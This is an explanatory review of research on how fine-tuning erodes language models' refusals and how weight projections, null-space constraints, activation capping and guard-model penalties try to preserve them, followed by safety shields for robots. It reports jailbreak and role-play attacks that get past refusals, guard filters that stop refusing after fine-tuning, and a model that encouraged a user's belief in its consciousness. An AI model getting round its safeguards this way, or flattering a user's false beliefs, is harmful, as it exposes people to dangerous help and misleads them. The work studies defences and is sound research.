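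## Can safety be kept by projecting a model's weights or activations?

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when every training example is harmless. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta, on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. The share of harmful requests that drew an unsafe reply rose from 2.4% to 8.8%, and to 56% when 10% of the training examples were harmful. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, found a much larger effect from harmless data. After ordinary fine-tuning on film reviews, news topics or mathematics, the same model gave unsafe replies to 52% of harmful requests on average. The training settings seem to matter a lot. In one test from the same paper, a higher learning rate, which makes each training step larger, raised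 the share of harmful requests that drew unsafe replies from 53% to 80%.

A common explanation for why fine-tuning damages safety is that a few training examples push the weights in directions that conflict with it, in which case developers could find and delete those examples. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that such examples can cause the damage but that it also happens without them. On its account, the model still represents harmful requests internally after fine-tuning, but the late layers stop turning that representation into a refusal.

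Developers can instead restrict the update itself. In a reinforcement learning method that Tsung-Yen Yang and colleagues published in 2020, each round of training first changed the policy to raise its reward, then projected the result back onto the set of policies that met the constraints. This works if someone can measure how far a policy violates a constraint. With a language model, nobody knows which weights make it refuse dangerous requests, so researchers look for a simpler set of permitted updates that might substitute for the set of those weights.

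### Two sets of permitted updates

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that freezes each weight matrix $W$ and learns a correction $\Delta W = BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices. Safe LoRA (Hsu et al., 2024) projects these corrections into a subspace derived from $D = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{base}}$, the difference between the weights of an aligned model and those of a base model that has had no safety training.

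A singular value decomposition finds the main directions of $D$. It writes the matrix as

$$D = U\Sigma V^{\top} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top},$$

where the $u_i$ have length one and are at right angles to each other, as are the $v_i$, and the numbers $\sigma_i$ run from largest to smallest. If $U_k$ contains the first $k$ of the $u_i$, the designer can use the linear projector $P_k = U_k U_k^{\top}$ either to keep only the part of the update in these main alignment directions, $P_k\,\Delta W$, or to remove it, $(I - P_k)\,\Delta W$.

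Keeping the part and removing it permit exactly opposite updates, so we can't tell from the algebra which one is safe. Both options sound reasonable, because keeping the part permits only the kinds of change that alignment training made, while removing it protects what alignment training put there.

The other approach starts from harmful prompts that the model currently refuses. The designer runs them through the model and records the inputs that reach each layer, as the columns of a matrix $X$. The layer's output on these inputs is $WX$. Fine-tuning leaves that output alone if $(W + \Delta W)X = WX$, which means

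$$\Delta W\, X = 0.$$

Since $X$ has a column for every recorded token, it is easier to work with the smaller square matrix $C = XX^{\top}$. A decomposition $C = Q\Lambda Q^{\top}$ gives its eigenvectors, the columns of $Q$, and their eigenvalues. If an eigenvector $q$ has eigenvalue zero, then

$$0 = q^{\top} C q = \|X^{\top} q\|^2,$$

so $q$ is at right angles to every recorded input. Let $\hat{Q}$ contain all such eigenvectors and let $P = \hat{Q}\hat{Q}^{\top}$. Then $PX = 0$, and replacing each update $\Delta W$ with $\Delta W P$ satisfies the condition. Researchers call this a null-space constraint.

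Suppose a toy layer has two inputs and one output, a refusal score, and the model refuses if the score is above 1. The weights are $(1, 1)$ and the recorded harmful prompt produces the input $(0.6, 0.8)$, so its score is 1.4. The only direction at right angles to this input is $(0.8, -0.6)$, which gives

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.64 & -0.48 \\ -0.48 & 0.36 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Fine-tuning would apply the update $(-5, 0)$, and the projection changes it to $(-3.2, 2.4)$. The recorded prompt's score changes by $-3.2 \times 0.6 + 2.4 \times 0.8 = 0$, so the model still refuses it. A different harmful prompt has the input $(0.8, 0.6)$ and also had a score of 1.4. Its score changes by $-3.2 \times 0.8 + 2.4 \times 0.6 = -1.12$, which leaves 0.28, and the model complies. The original update would have lowered this score by 4, so the projection made the drop smaller, but not small enough for the model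 to keep refusing.

Recording the second prompt as well would solve that problem, but the two inputs together span the whole plane, so $P$ would become zero and the layer couldn't learn anything. Real layers have more dimensions, but the same problem can arise. A layer in a 7-billion-parameter model may have 4,096 input dimensions, and a few hundred prompts contain more tokens than that, so there may be no direction exactly orthogonal to every recorded input. Peng and colleagues therefore also accept eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are small but not zero. This makes the protection approximate, and the error grows with the size of the update.

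Even an exact projection guarantees unchanged behaviour only on the inputs the designer recorded. If every layer obeys the constraint, the model computes the same probabilities as before for the first token after a recorded prompt. If the designer recorded only prompts, the probabilities of later tokens can still change, because they also depend on the reply so far.

### How well null-space methods work

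Zhang and colleagues' method, GuardSpace, combines the null-space projector with specially chosen starting values for the LoRA matrices. It freezes the parts of each weight matrix that respond most strongly to harmful prompts and trains only parts that hardly respond. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K with different shares of harmful examples in the training data. Before fine-tuning, the model gave unsafe replies to 2.4% of harmful requests and solved 13.8% of the GSM8K problems. AsFT, a rival method, penalises updates in directions it treats as harmful.

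| Method | Unsafe replies (%), no harmful data | 10% harmful | 20% harmful | Accuracy (%), no harmful data | 10% harmful | 20% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 8.8 | 56.0 | 60.0 | 24.6 | 23.8 | 24.6 |
| Safe LoRA | 8.8 | 36.0 | 40.8 | 24.6 | 23.6 | 24.0 |
| AsFT | 2.4 | 14.4 | 20.8 | 23.2 | 26.0 | 24.8 |
| GuardSpace | 2.8 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 26.0 | 28.0 | 24.4 |

The scores are noisy. With 15% harmful data, for instance, ordinary LoRA produced fewer unsafe replies than with 5%. But noise can't plausibly explain a gap between 60% and 2.4%. The method also worked on two other models. With 10% harmful data, it cut unsafe replies from 30% to 3.2% for Qwen-2-7B and from 50% to 2.8% for Gemma-2-9B, with accuracy within about a point of ordinary LoRA's. (Gemma would have been better off without any fine-tuning, which lowered its accuracy from 77% to about 70%.)

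Nearly all the protection came from the projector. Removing it raised the rate of unsafe replies from 3.6% to 52%, while removing the special starting point raised it only to 5.2%. As expected from the toy example, recording more prompts also helped. The rate was 24.8% with a projector built from 120 prompts, but between 4% and 6% with more than about 220. The harmful requests in the test were new to the model, so a few hundred prompts seem to cover most of the directions involved in ordinary harmful requests.

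Peng and colleagues argue that restricting weights is not enough. If a layer computes $y = f(Wh)$ from its input $h$, a small change in its output is roughly

$$\Delta y \approx f'(Wh) \odot (W\,\Delta h + \Delta W\, h),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The projection controls $\Delta W\, h$, but the output can still change through $\Delta h$. This is correct for one layer taken alone. For a fixed prompt, though, a layer's input can change only if an earlier layer's weights have changed, so the argument has no force against an exact projection of every layer. It does apply to their own projection, which is approximate and acts on one weight matrix in each block of the network.

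Their remedy adds a penalty during training. A sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations as a long list of features with only a few active at once, identifies features connected with refusing. The penalty discourages these features from changing on harmful prompts. Averaged over three harmless tasks, using the projection and penalty together cut unsafe replies from 52% to 11% for Llama-2-7B, from 66% to 10% for Llama-3-8B, from 42% to 10% for Gemma-2-9B and from 64% to 24% for Mistral-7B. Accuracy stayed within one point of ordinary fine-tuning. In their tests, the projection alone beat most rival methods, and adding the penalty improved the results further.

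The protection weakened with more harmful data and with a high learning rate. After fine-tuning on film reviews with 5% harmful data, Llama-2-7B gave unsafe replies to 10.5% of harmful requests. This rose to 22.6% with 20% harmful data and 30.8% with 50%, compared with 82% for ordinary fine-tuning. A high learning rate raised the figure to 68%, as one would expect from an approximate constraint when updates get larger.

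### Changing the coordinates

*Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (Kim, Won and colleagues, 2026) also starts from recorded activations but allows some change in every direction. Its method, WSR-Tune, takes the eigenvectors $U$ of the matrix of recorded activations and rewrites each weight matrix as $\widetilde{W} = WU$. Each entry in column $j$ of $\widetilde{W}$ describes how the layer responds to inputs along the direction $u_j$. WSR-Tune measures how strongly each entry affects the model's refusals, freezes the most important 10% and trains the others. In these coordinates, the projection sets the corresponding 10% of the update's entries to zero.

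They fine-tuned six models on mathematics and then attacked them with direct harmful requests and three automated jailbreak methods, which rewrite a request to get past a model's refusals. They counted an attack as successful if the reply didn't begin with a standard refusal phrase. This test is crude, but using a language model as a judge gave the same overall pattern of results.

| Model | Successful attacks (%), ordinary fine-tuning | WSR-Tune | Accuracy (%), ordinary fine-tuning | WSR-Tune |
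|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 20.8 | 6.9 | 41.2 | 39.0 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 10.0 | 1.4 | 45.9 | 49.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 8.7 | 6.4 | 21.5 | 22.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 9.3 | 5.6 | 12.1 | 13.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 3.6 | 2.7 | 67.3 | 70.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 5.4 | 5.0 | 69.8 | 70.8 |

The improvement is large for the two Llama-2 models and small for the others, which ordinary fine-tuning had damaged less. Some other methods produced slightly safer models that learned much less. With AsFT, for example, only 5.3% of attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat succeeded, but the model's accuracy was only 19.7%.

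It is less clear how much the new coordinates contribute. When Kim and colleagues froze the most important weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat in the original coordinates, the attack success rate already fell from 20.8% to 9.2%. Changing the coordinates lowered it only a little further, to 6.9%, and reduced accuracy by 1.4 points. The coordinates mattered more in a separately safety-tuned Llama-2-7B, where freezing 10% of the weights cut the attack success rate from 54% to 34% in the original coordinates and to 15% in the new ones.

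These scores can't be compared across papers. Ordinary fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K gave 24% accuracy in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, 41% in Kim and colleagues' and 71% in Peng and colleagues'.

### The case against separate safety directions

All these methods assume that a model's weights or activations contain directions that matter much more for safety than for other abilities. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested this assumption on five models (Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B and three sizes of Qwen-2.5). They computed candidate safety directions from the difference between the base model and its aligned version, and from how the base model changed when trained only on safe answers.

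They fine-tuned the models on 20,000 mathematics problems, 4,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs, or a mixture with 20% harmful data. They then projected the updates and measured accuracy on GSM8K. A language model scored the harmfulness of replies to dangerous requests from 1 to 5. For comparison, they used two kinds of random subspace of the same size. One contained directions picked at random from the same weight difference, and the other came from a matrix of random numbers.

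The subspace spanned by the candidate directions contained about the same share of an update's squared size whether the update was useful or harmful, and random subspaces contained about as much. If the directions were specific to safety, harmful updates should have been concentrated in them. The candidate directions did affect behaviour more than random ones. Keeping the part of a mathematics update that lay in the main alignment directions improved accuracy more than keeping the same amount in random directions, but keeping that part of a harmful update also made the model more harmful. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these are simply directions in which any training has a large effect.

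The contaminated data are the most practical test because a developer would want to remove the harm and keep the mathematics. Ponkshe and colleagues found that removing the main alignment directions from the update reduced harmfulness about as fast as removing random ones, and accuracy fell faster. They found the same trade-off when they did the reverse and kept only some of the directions. The table gives the scores for Qwen-2.5 3B.

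| Share of directions kept | Accuracy, alignment directions (%) | Accuracy, random (%) | Harmfulness, alignment directions | Harmfulness, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before fine-tuning) | 61 | 61 | 1.47 | 1.47 |
| 1% | 63 | 62 | 1.49 | 1.45 |
| 25% | 64 | 63 | 1.58 | 1.50 |
| 50% | 65 | 64 | 1.69 | 1.57 |
| 75% | 68 | 65 | 1.76 | 1.75 |
| 99% | 69 | 68 | 1.83 | 1.83 |
| Whole update | 73 | 73 | 1.99 | 1.99 |

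Keeping 75% of the alignment directions preserved 58% of the gain in accuracy and 56% of the rise in harmfulness, so a designer who wants to halve the rise in harmfulness has to give up roughly half the gain in accuracy. However, the full contaminated update raised harmfulness by only half a point on a five-point scale, so this test could miss a modest separation between accuracy gains and harm.

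There might still be a safety subspace that neither weight difference reveals. To look for one, Ponkshe and colleagues measured how much the main directions of different updates overlap. If $Q_V$ and $Q_W$ contain the main directions of two updates, with $k_V$ and $k_W$ columns, the overlap is

$$\frac{\|Q_V^{\top} Q_W\|_F^2}{\min(k_V, k_W)},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ adds up the squares of all the entries. It is 0 if the two subspaces are at right angles and 1 if they are the same, or if one contains the other. Two random subspaces with 100 directions each, in a space of 4,096 dimensions, overlap by about 0.024 on average.

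The useful and harmful updates shared the most directions, although the harmful and alignment updates might be expected to, since harmful training undoes what alignment training did. In the models trained only on safe answers, the useful and safety updates overlapped the most. Ponkshe and colleagues found no single layer where safety could be separated from learning, and a different method of safety training gave the same results.

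The pattern was similar for the models' activations, which were recorded on 5,000 mathematics problems and on two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts. Activations from the two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with those from the mathematics problems.

This last result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the measure compares only the directions in which activations vary most. Two groups of prompts can vary along the same hundred directions and still differ reliably along another. Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that removing a single direction from a model's activations can strongly change whether it refuses. A useful safety direction can therefore exist even when the broad subspaces overlap.

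### Do the newer results answer the challenge?

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that projections are unlikely to reduce harm without a comparable loss of usefulness. GuardSpace is a clear counterexample in at least one setting. With the same 20% share of harmful data, it reduced unsafe replies from 60% to 2.4%, while accuracy fell only from 24.6% to 24.4%.

This is possible because the methods use different subspaces. In their weight experiments, Ponkshe and colleagues took directions from differences between models, as Safe LoRA does. GuardSpace, Peng and colleagues' method and WSR-Tune take them from activations on harmful prompts. A null-space constraint requires harmful prompts to produce inputs different enough from those of the new task that the model can change its response to one and not the other. Harmful and useful updates don't have to lie in different directions. Mathematics problems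 and requests for help with a crime probably produce inputs that differ enough.

Zhang and colleagues got mixed results when they tested Safe LoRA. On Qwen-2-7B, it cut unsafe replies from 30% to 10.4%, but accuracy fell from 66.4% to 50.4%, close to the 49% measured before fine-tuning. This is the trade-off Ponkshe and colleagues describe. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, however, it cut unsafe replies from 56% to 36% and left accuracy almost unchanged.

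In the newer experiments, Zhang and colleagues compare their projector only with no projector. Accuracy held up, so the projector can't have worked just by preventing the model from learning. But a random projector of the same size would show how much of the protection comes from recording harmful prompts in particular. Ponkshe and colleagues made a similar comparison, using random subspaces to test whether the choice of directions matters at all.

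The choice of tasks also favours these methods, because film reviews, news topics and school mathematics have little in common with dangerous requests. The hardest case would be training a model to answer toxicologists' questions about poisons, since those questions may closely resemble the recorded prompts. A projector that preserves the old responses to the recorded prompts would also block much of the new learning. Peng and colleagues tested medical questions, and Llama-2-7B reached 94.5% accuracy with 7.2% unsafe replies, compared with 93.8% and 46.8% for ordinary fine-tuning. That is encouraging, but questions about published medical research are still very different from requests for a poison.

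*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) makes the theoretical objection that an update which starts at right angles to the safety directions will not stay there as training continues, because the curvature of the training objective bends its path towards them. The paper derives a loss of alignment that grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the training time would multiply that loss by 16. Intuitively, a steady acceleration produces a displacement that grows with the square of time, so if the damage grows with the square of the displacement, it grows with the fourth power of time.

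If the same projector is applied at every step, permitted updates always add up to another permitted update, which rules out the simplest version of this objection. The objection still matters if the directions that carry safety change as the model learns, because the projector would then protect the wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues trained for eight passes through the data, and with the projector, the success rate of harmful requests stayed near its minimum throughout. Without it, the rate exceeded 20% after six or seven passes. Much longer training could still give a different result.

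### Limiting activations while the model runs

Designers can also project the activations as the model writes, without changing the weights. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Assistant Axis* to keep models in their usual role as helpful assistants. A user can sometimes get dangerous advice by telling a model to play a criminal, and long emotional or philosophical conversations can have a similar effect without anyone intending it.

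To find the relevant direction, Lu and colleagues asked models 240 questions under instructions to play each of 275 characters, such as a reviewer, a jester or a ghost. They averaged the activations over the replies in which the model fully adopted a character and subtracted this from the average for its normal replies. The result is a direction $v$, the Assistant Axis. At each chosen layer, a method called activation capping changes the activations $h$ to

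$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0).$$

Here $v$ has length one, and the dot product $\langle h, v\rangle$ measures how assistant-like the activations are. If it is at least $\tau$, the activations stay the same. If it is lower, the formula adds just enough of $v$ to bring it up to $\tau$. For example, with $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $\tau = 2$, the activations $(1, 0.5)$ have a dot product of 1, so they become $(1.6, 1.3)$. Despite its name, the cap sets a minimum. An action shield uses the same closed-form projection for a single linear limit, but applies it to a steering command instead of activations.

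Lu and colleagues set $\tau$ at the 25th percentile of their recorded values, which was close to the average for normal replies. They capped eight of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and sixteen of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. On 1,100 prompts that used a character to request something harmful, capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60%. Anthropic, where several of the researchers work, puts the reduction at roughly 50% in its summary. Without capping, these prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, so more than a quarter would still succeed even with the larger reduction.

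The method appears to do little harm to capability. Lu and colleagues report no overall loss on four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some settings slightly improved the scores. They chose the layers and threshold using results from these same benchmarks, so the figures are probably a little optimistic. The benchmarks also leave out fiction and role play, where a writer may want the model to take on another voice, such as a ghost's. Requests for a particular author's voice were among the messages that moved models furthest from their usual role.

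In a few long conversations, capping had a clear effect. In one, a simulated user came to believe that Qwen was conscious and mentioned that relatives were worried. The original model encouraged the belief, while the capped model answered cautiously. Both versions received the same replayed user messages, so these examples don't show how a real conversation would have developed.

Anthropic describes capping as a light intervention that leaves most behaviour untouched. That depends on $\tau$ matching the model's normal range, which varies by language. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, computed the axis for Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. Its cosine similarity to the English axis, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, ranged from 0.91 for Spanish to 0.38 for Swahili. In all 30 non-English languages,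 the model's average normal activations lay below the English threshold. A cap set at the English threshold would alter even ordinary replies in those languages, most of all in languages with little text on the web. Yoo and colleagues measured activations but not the replies of a capped model, so nobody yet knows whether the extra correction makes those replies safer, worse or both.

### Fine-tuning the filter itself

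Some developers protect an agent with a guard model, a language model trained to filter the agent's inputs or outputs. Fine-tuning can change the guard model's weights too. For example, a hospital might fine-tune its guard model on medical conversations so that the model stops blocking ordinary questions about drugs.

Hossain, Puppala and colleagues fine-tuned three guard models on 2,000 harmless instruction-following examples (*When Safety Geometry Collapses*, 2026). They then gave each model 20 harmful prompts and searched its answers for refusal words. Granite Guardian's refusals fell from 85% to 0%, and all its answers became too unclear to classify. WildGuard's refusals fell from 35% to 5%, but LlamaGuard-3's rose from 5% to 15%.

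The collapse of Granite Guardian is too large to be chance, but the other results are hard to interpret. WildGuard's change amounts to six prompts. LlamaGuard-3 refused only one prompt in 20 before any fine-tuning, which suggests that the keyword search was a poor measure for a model built to label text. The fine-tuning also trained the guard models to follow general instructions. A careful hospital would instead train its guard on labelled examples of medical requests, which could do less damage.

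A larger test of WildGuard supports the main finding. Across four standard sets of harmful requests, the share of successful attacks rose from 9.2% to 17.1% after fine-tuning. By one measure, WildGuard's activations separated harmful from harmless prompts about as well as before, although the distance between the two groups shrank. Hossain and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly damaged how the model uses this distinction, much as *When Safety Routing Breaks* describes for ordinary chat models.

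To prevent the damage, Hossain and colleagues used a penalty instead of a projection. The penalty applies when activations move in the directions that best separate harmful from harmless prompts, and it becomes stronger when the new task conflicts with safety. With it, Granite Guardian kept a refusal rate of 75%, and the rate of successful attacks on WildGuard fell to 3.6%, lower than before fine-tuning. However, 10% of attacks involving physical harm succeeded against WildGuard after training with the penalty, while none had succeeded against the original or the ordinarily fine-tuned version. Hossain and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of such prompts in the set used to define the protected directions, but the category had so few tests that the 10% may represent a single reply.

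## How often do projected systems misbehave in conditions they were not built for?

There is no general rate. In recent tests, the share of trials in which a projected system failed ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the system, how far conditions had changed and what the researchers counted as a failure.

Three things can go wrong in new conditions. Suppose a hospital's delivery robot has a shield that stops it from touching people, walls and furniture. The robot works well in the building where engineers trained it, and the hospital then moves it to a new wing. If the new wing has glass doors that the robot's laser scanner can't detect, the shield's model of the surroundings is wrong, and the robot may hit a door. If the corridors are narrower, the shield may find no action it can prove safe, so the robot avoids collisions but makes no deliveries. And if the shield steers the robot around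 a trolley and into a corner unlike anything in its training, the policy may fail to get it out.

Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. A more cautious shield prevents some collisions but makes the robot stall more often, and frequent corrections can take the robot further from the situations its policy was trained on. A success rate alone doesn't show which problem occurred.

A correction can also cause a harm that the rule leaves out. ShieldNN, an early filter for steering a simulated car away from obstacles, increased the number of kerb strikes, which its rule didn't cover. Another early test, of model predictive shielding, used a changed version of cart-pole, a task in which a cart has to keep a pole balanced. Such a test shows how the policy copes with the change, and it also tests the shield's assumptions if nobody updates the shield's model to match the new task.

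### Shields that learn from camera images

Most shields need to know the positions and speeds of the objects around them. Many robots have only camera images, and it's hard to write a formula for "the tower is about to fall over". A latent-space shield therefore uses a world model, a neural network that compresses each image into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how the list will change after an action. Another network learns from labelled examples to give each latent state $z$ a margin $\ell(z)$, which is negative if a failure has happened and positive otherwise. The shield then estimates a safety value

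$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\; \max_a V(z')\Big\},$$

where $z'$ is the predicted next state after action $a$. This is the smallest margin that the robot will encounter if it acts as safely as possible from now on. If the value after a proposed action is too low, the shield carries out the action with the highest value instead.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) uses a toy car to show how a shield that relies on a world model can fail. The model's training images never showed the car inside a danger zone. The model predicted that a car driving into the zone would jump to a safe place elsewhere, so a shield that relies on this prediction will let the car enter. Such errors also corrupt the fallback, because a search for the action with the highest value tends to find actions whose danger the model underestimates.

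Their remedy, UNISafe, treats a very uncertain prediction as if it were a failure. For the robot arms described below, five small networks with different starting weights each predict a probability distribution $f_k$ over the next latent state. With $K$ networks, the uncertainty is

$$u = H\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} f_k\Big) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} H(f_k),$$

where $H$ is a form of entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If all the networks make the same prediction, the two terms cancel and $u$ is zero, even if the outcome is partly random and the prediction is therefore broad. Strong disagreement makes $u$ large, which suggests that the training data didn't cover the situation.

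The shield also needs a threshold for $u$. In one task, Seo and colleagues set it using 100 recordings held out from training. They computed the 95th percentile of the uncertainty values in each recording and used the 96th smallest of these percentiles as the threshold. A new recording from the same source then has at least a 95% chance of staying below the threshold for at least 95% of its steps. This limits false alarms in familiar conditions, but it doesn't guarantee that $u$ will exceed the threshold in unfamiliar ones.

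In that task, a simulated robot arm had to pull out the middle block of a stack of three without dropping the top one. Seo and colleagues trained the world model and shields on 3,000 recordings of a policy called Dreamer. They tested the shields with Dreamer and with a diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually refining random noise. The diffusion policy had learned from 200 safe examples. In a harder version, they changed the blocks' size, weight and friction.

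With the usual blocks, the plain latent-space shield reduced Dreamer's failure rate from 41% to 30% but raised the diffusion policy's from 44% to 51%. With the changed blocks, Dreamer's rate fell from 52% to 49% and the diffusion policy's rose from 58% to 62%. With the main experiment's 1,000 starting positions, a 7-point rise is unlikely to be chance, but a 4-point rise could be. The shield probably did worse with the diffusion policy because it was trained on data from Dreamer, and the diffusion policy reached situations that data did not cover.

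Adding the uncertainty estimate cut the diffusion policy's failure rate with the usual blocks to 15%. However, its success rate rose only from 52% without a shield to 57%, while the share of attempts that ran out of time rose from 4% to 28%. Most of the prevented failures therefore became timeouts. With the changed blocks, most of them became successes. Failures fell from 58% to 31%, successes rose from 17% to 38%, and timeouts rose from 25% to 31%.

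The uncertainty estimate helps less when the training data cover the dangers well. In a version of the toy-car task, Seo and colleagues started with 1,000 safe recordings and added different numbers of random drives, some of which ended in failure. With no random drives, the plain shield told safe states from unsafe ones with a balanced accuracy of 50%, no better than guessing, while UNISafe reached 84%. With 500 random drives, both reached 97%.

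They also tested a real robot arm that plays Jenga, a game in which players remove blocks from a tower. They replayed 50 recorded command sequences that had each knocked the tower over. The tower still fell in 82% of replays with the plain shield and 8% with UNISafe. Since all the recordings were of failures, the replays don't show how often either shield would interfere with good play.

Seo and colleagues warn that a learned shield can behave unpredictably, or even increase the danger, if the robot starts in an unfamiliar situation. They therefore add a check on the fallback action, so that the robot halts and asks for help if that action's uncertainty is also above the threshold. In the Jenga task, the arm kept working when the target block had a different colour, but halted when the scene looked very different from the training images. Halting is reasonable for an arm on a table, but not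 for a car in the fast lane of a motorway.

### Checking whether the robot can still stop

Cinun and Hu (2026), in *SAFTER*, tested how well a filter with a hand-written model works in new surroundings. Their simulated four-legged robot walks to a goal among fixed obstacles, which it detects with a laser scanner. Before each command, the filter predicts what would happen if the robot braked to a stop. It checks up to 120 measured obstacle points at 20 moments over the next four seconds, for up to 2,400 conditions. It also checks the current motion and the final resting state.

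To avoid solving a problem with thousands of constraints, SAFTER combines the margins $c_1, \dots, c_n$ into a smooth minimum,

$$-\frac{1}{\kappa}\ln\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-\kappa c_i},$$

where a larger $\kappa$ gives a closer approximation to the true minimum. The result is never larger than the smallest margin, so if it is positive, every condition holds. This leaves a single linear limit on the command, and the filter can use the same closed-form projection as a simple barrier function. On a graphics processor, the whole calculation took 2.5 milliseconds, compared with 30.5 for a solver that handled the conditions separately.

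Cinun and Hu trained the policy on five maps with the filter on and then ran it 500 times in each of three new environments. The low-shift environment kept the rows of obstacles from the training maps but added more obstacles and swapped the start and goal areas. The medium-shift environment had narrower passages between the rows. The high-shift environment had obstacles of new sizes and shapes and even tighter gaps.

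The robot reached its goal in 98.8%, 88.6% and 61.4% of runs respectively. No run timed out, so every other run ended in a collision, a fall or contact with the outer wall. Cinun and Hu don't count these outcomes separately, so some may be falls, which the filter's rule doesn't cover.

Their safety theorem applies to a simplified robot whose filter updates continuously. In the experiments, the filter updates ten times a second, so the robot can move 20 centimetres between updates at its top commanded speed of 2 metres per second. The theorem also leaves out hidden obstacles and errors in the robot's walking. Tighter gaps leave less room for such errors, which may be why failures rose so much.

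A policy without a filter failed in 82.6% of high-shift runs. Yang and colleagues' *CBF-RL*, which had nearly always succeeded in its own tests, failed in 53.6% of these runs and timed out in another 15.4%. SEA-Nav, another method with a filter, failed in only 6.2% of low-shift runs but in every high-shift run. A version of SAFTER that used a solver instead of the formula failed in 0.6% of runs at low shift, 25.0% at medium shift and 32.6% at high shift, which was worse than SAFTER at medium shift but slightly better at the other two levels. Filters that checked only the current state did much worse than either version, so most of the benefit seems to come from checking whether the robot can still stop.

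This caution made SAFTER slower. In the high-shift environment, its successful runs took 29 seconds on average, compared with 25 to 26 seconds for the filters that checked only the current state. On a real robot, SAFTER succeeded in 73.3% of 30 trials in one layout and 76.7% of 30 in another. The next-best method succeeded in 63.3% of trials in the first layout and 16.7% in the second.

### The same filter with differently trained policies

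SAFTER treats the filter as the last layer of the policy, so training uses the projection's derivative. Cinun and Hu tested a shortcut that ignores this derivative and assumes that any change in the proposed command changes the executed command by the same amount. They also tried training without the penalty for interventions. The filter worked the same way in all four versions. Each cell gives the percentages of runs that succeeded, timed out and failed, in that order.

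| Training | Low shift | Medium shift | High shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct derivative, penalty | 98.8 / 0 / 1.2 | 88.6 / 0 / 11.4 | 61.4 / 0 / 38.6 |
| Correct derivative, no penalty | 95.6 / 4.2 / 0.2 | 94.4 / 3.8 / 1.8 | 76.2 / 3.2 / 20.6 |
| Derivative ignored, penalty | 89.8 / 0 / 10.2 | 41.6 / 0 / 58.4 | 6.2 / 0 / 93.8 |
| Derivative ignored, no penalty | 76.8 / 0 / 23.2 | 9.0 / 0 / 91.0 | 2.0 / 0 / 98.0 |

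Ignoring the derivative cut success under high shift from 61.4% to 6.2%, possibly because it gives the policy a false signal. Suppose the filter limits the robot to 1 metre per second and the critic's estimates favour going faster. If training ignores the derivative, it keeps raising the proposed speed, although the robot still moves at 1 metre per second. The correct derivative removes this signal. Markgraf and colleagues showed that it can also remove a useful signal, but in these tests the false signal evidently did more harm than losing a useful one.

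Dropping the penalty while keeping the correct derivative raised the success rate at medium and high shift and lowered it at low shift. The drop at low shift came entirely from timeouts, and collisions, falls and wall contacts became rarer in all three environments. For a robot that works near people, more timeouts and fewer collisions would usually be preferable. The penalty may have trained the policy to move in ways that avoided corrections on the training maps but worked less well in narrower passages. When training ignored the derivative, the penalty helped in every environment, probably because it discouraged extreme proposals.

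With the same filter and obstacles, the high-shift failure rate ranged from 20.6% to 98.0% depending on the policy. If the filter's guarantee had fully held in the simulator, no policy could have made the robot hit an obstacle the scanner had detected. The exact figures may vary if the policies are retrained, because the spreads Cinun and Hu report come from repeated tests, not repeated training.

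### Corrections that confuse an imitation-trained policy

SAFTER's policy learned with its filter on, so its training included being steered off course. Diffusion policies for robot arms usually learn by imitating recordings of people controlling the arm without a filter. If a filter pushes the arm sideways to avoid someone's hand, the arm may end up in a position that appears in none of the recordings.

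*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) proposed path-consistent filtering. Its filter, PACS, can slow or stop a robot arm but never takes it off its intended path. The policy outputs a short sequence of actions, and PACS turns them into a smooth path. The backup manoeuvre is to brake along this path, and PACS checks it against every movement a nearby person could make within stated limits on speed and acceleration.

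Even an unexpected pause could produce unfamiliar inputs for a policy trained only on continuous movement. To prevent this, Römer and colleagues give the policy camera images and joint angles but no speeds, so its inputs are much the same whether the arm is waiting or moving.

Römer and colleagues first compared PACS with a control-barrier filter, which can push the arm off its path, on three simulated tasks with a moving ball as an obstacle. The barrier filter completed 4% of the attempts on average. PACS completed 69% when it had to prevent any contact with a moving arm and 72% when it allowed gentle contact. The same controller completed 70% with the safety stops switched off, so the stops had almost no effect on the completion rate. A different unsafe controller completed 91%. The researchers attribute the gap on the hardest task mostly to small errors in converting hand movements into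 joint movements.

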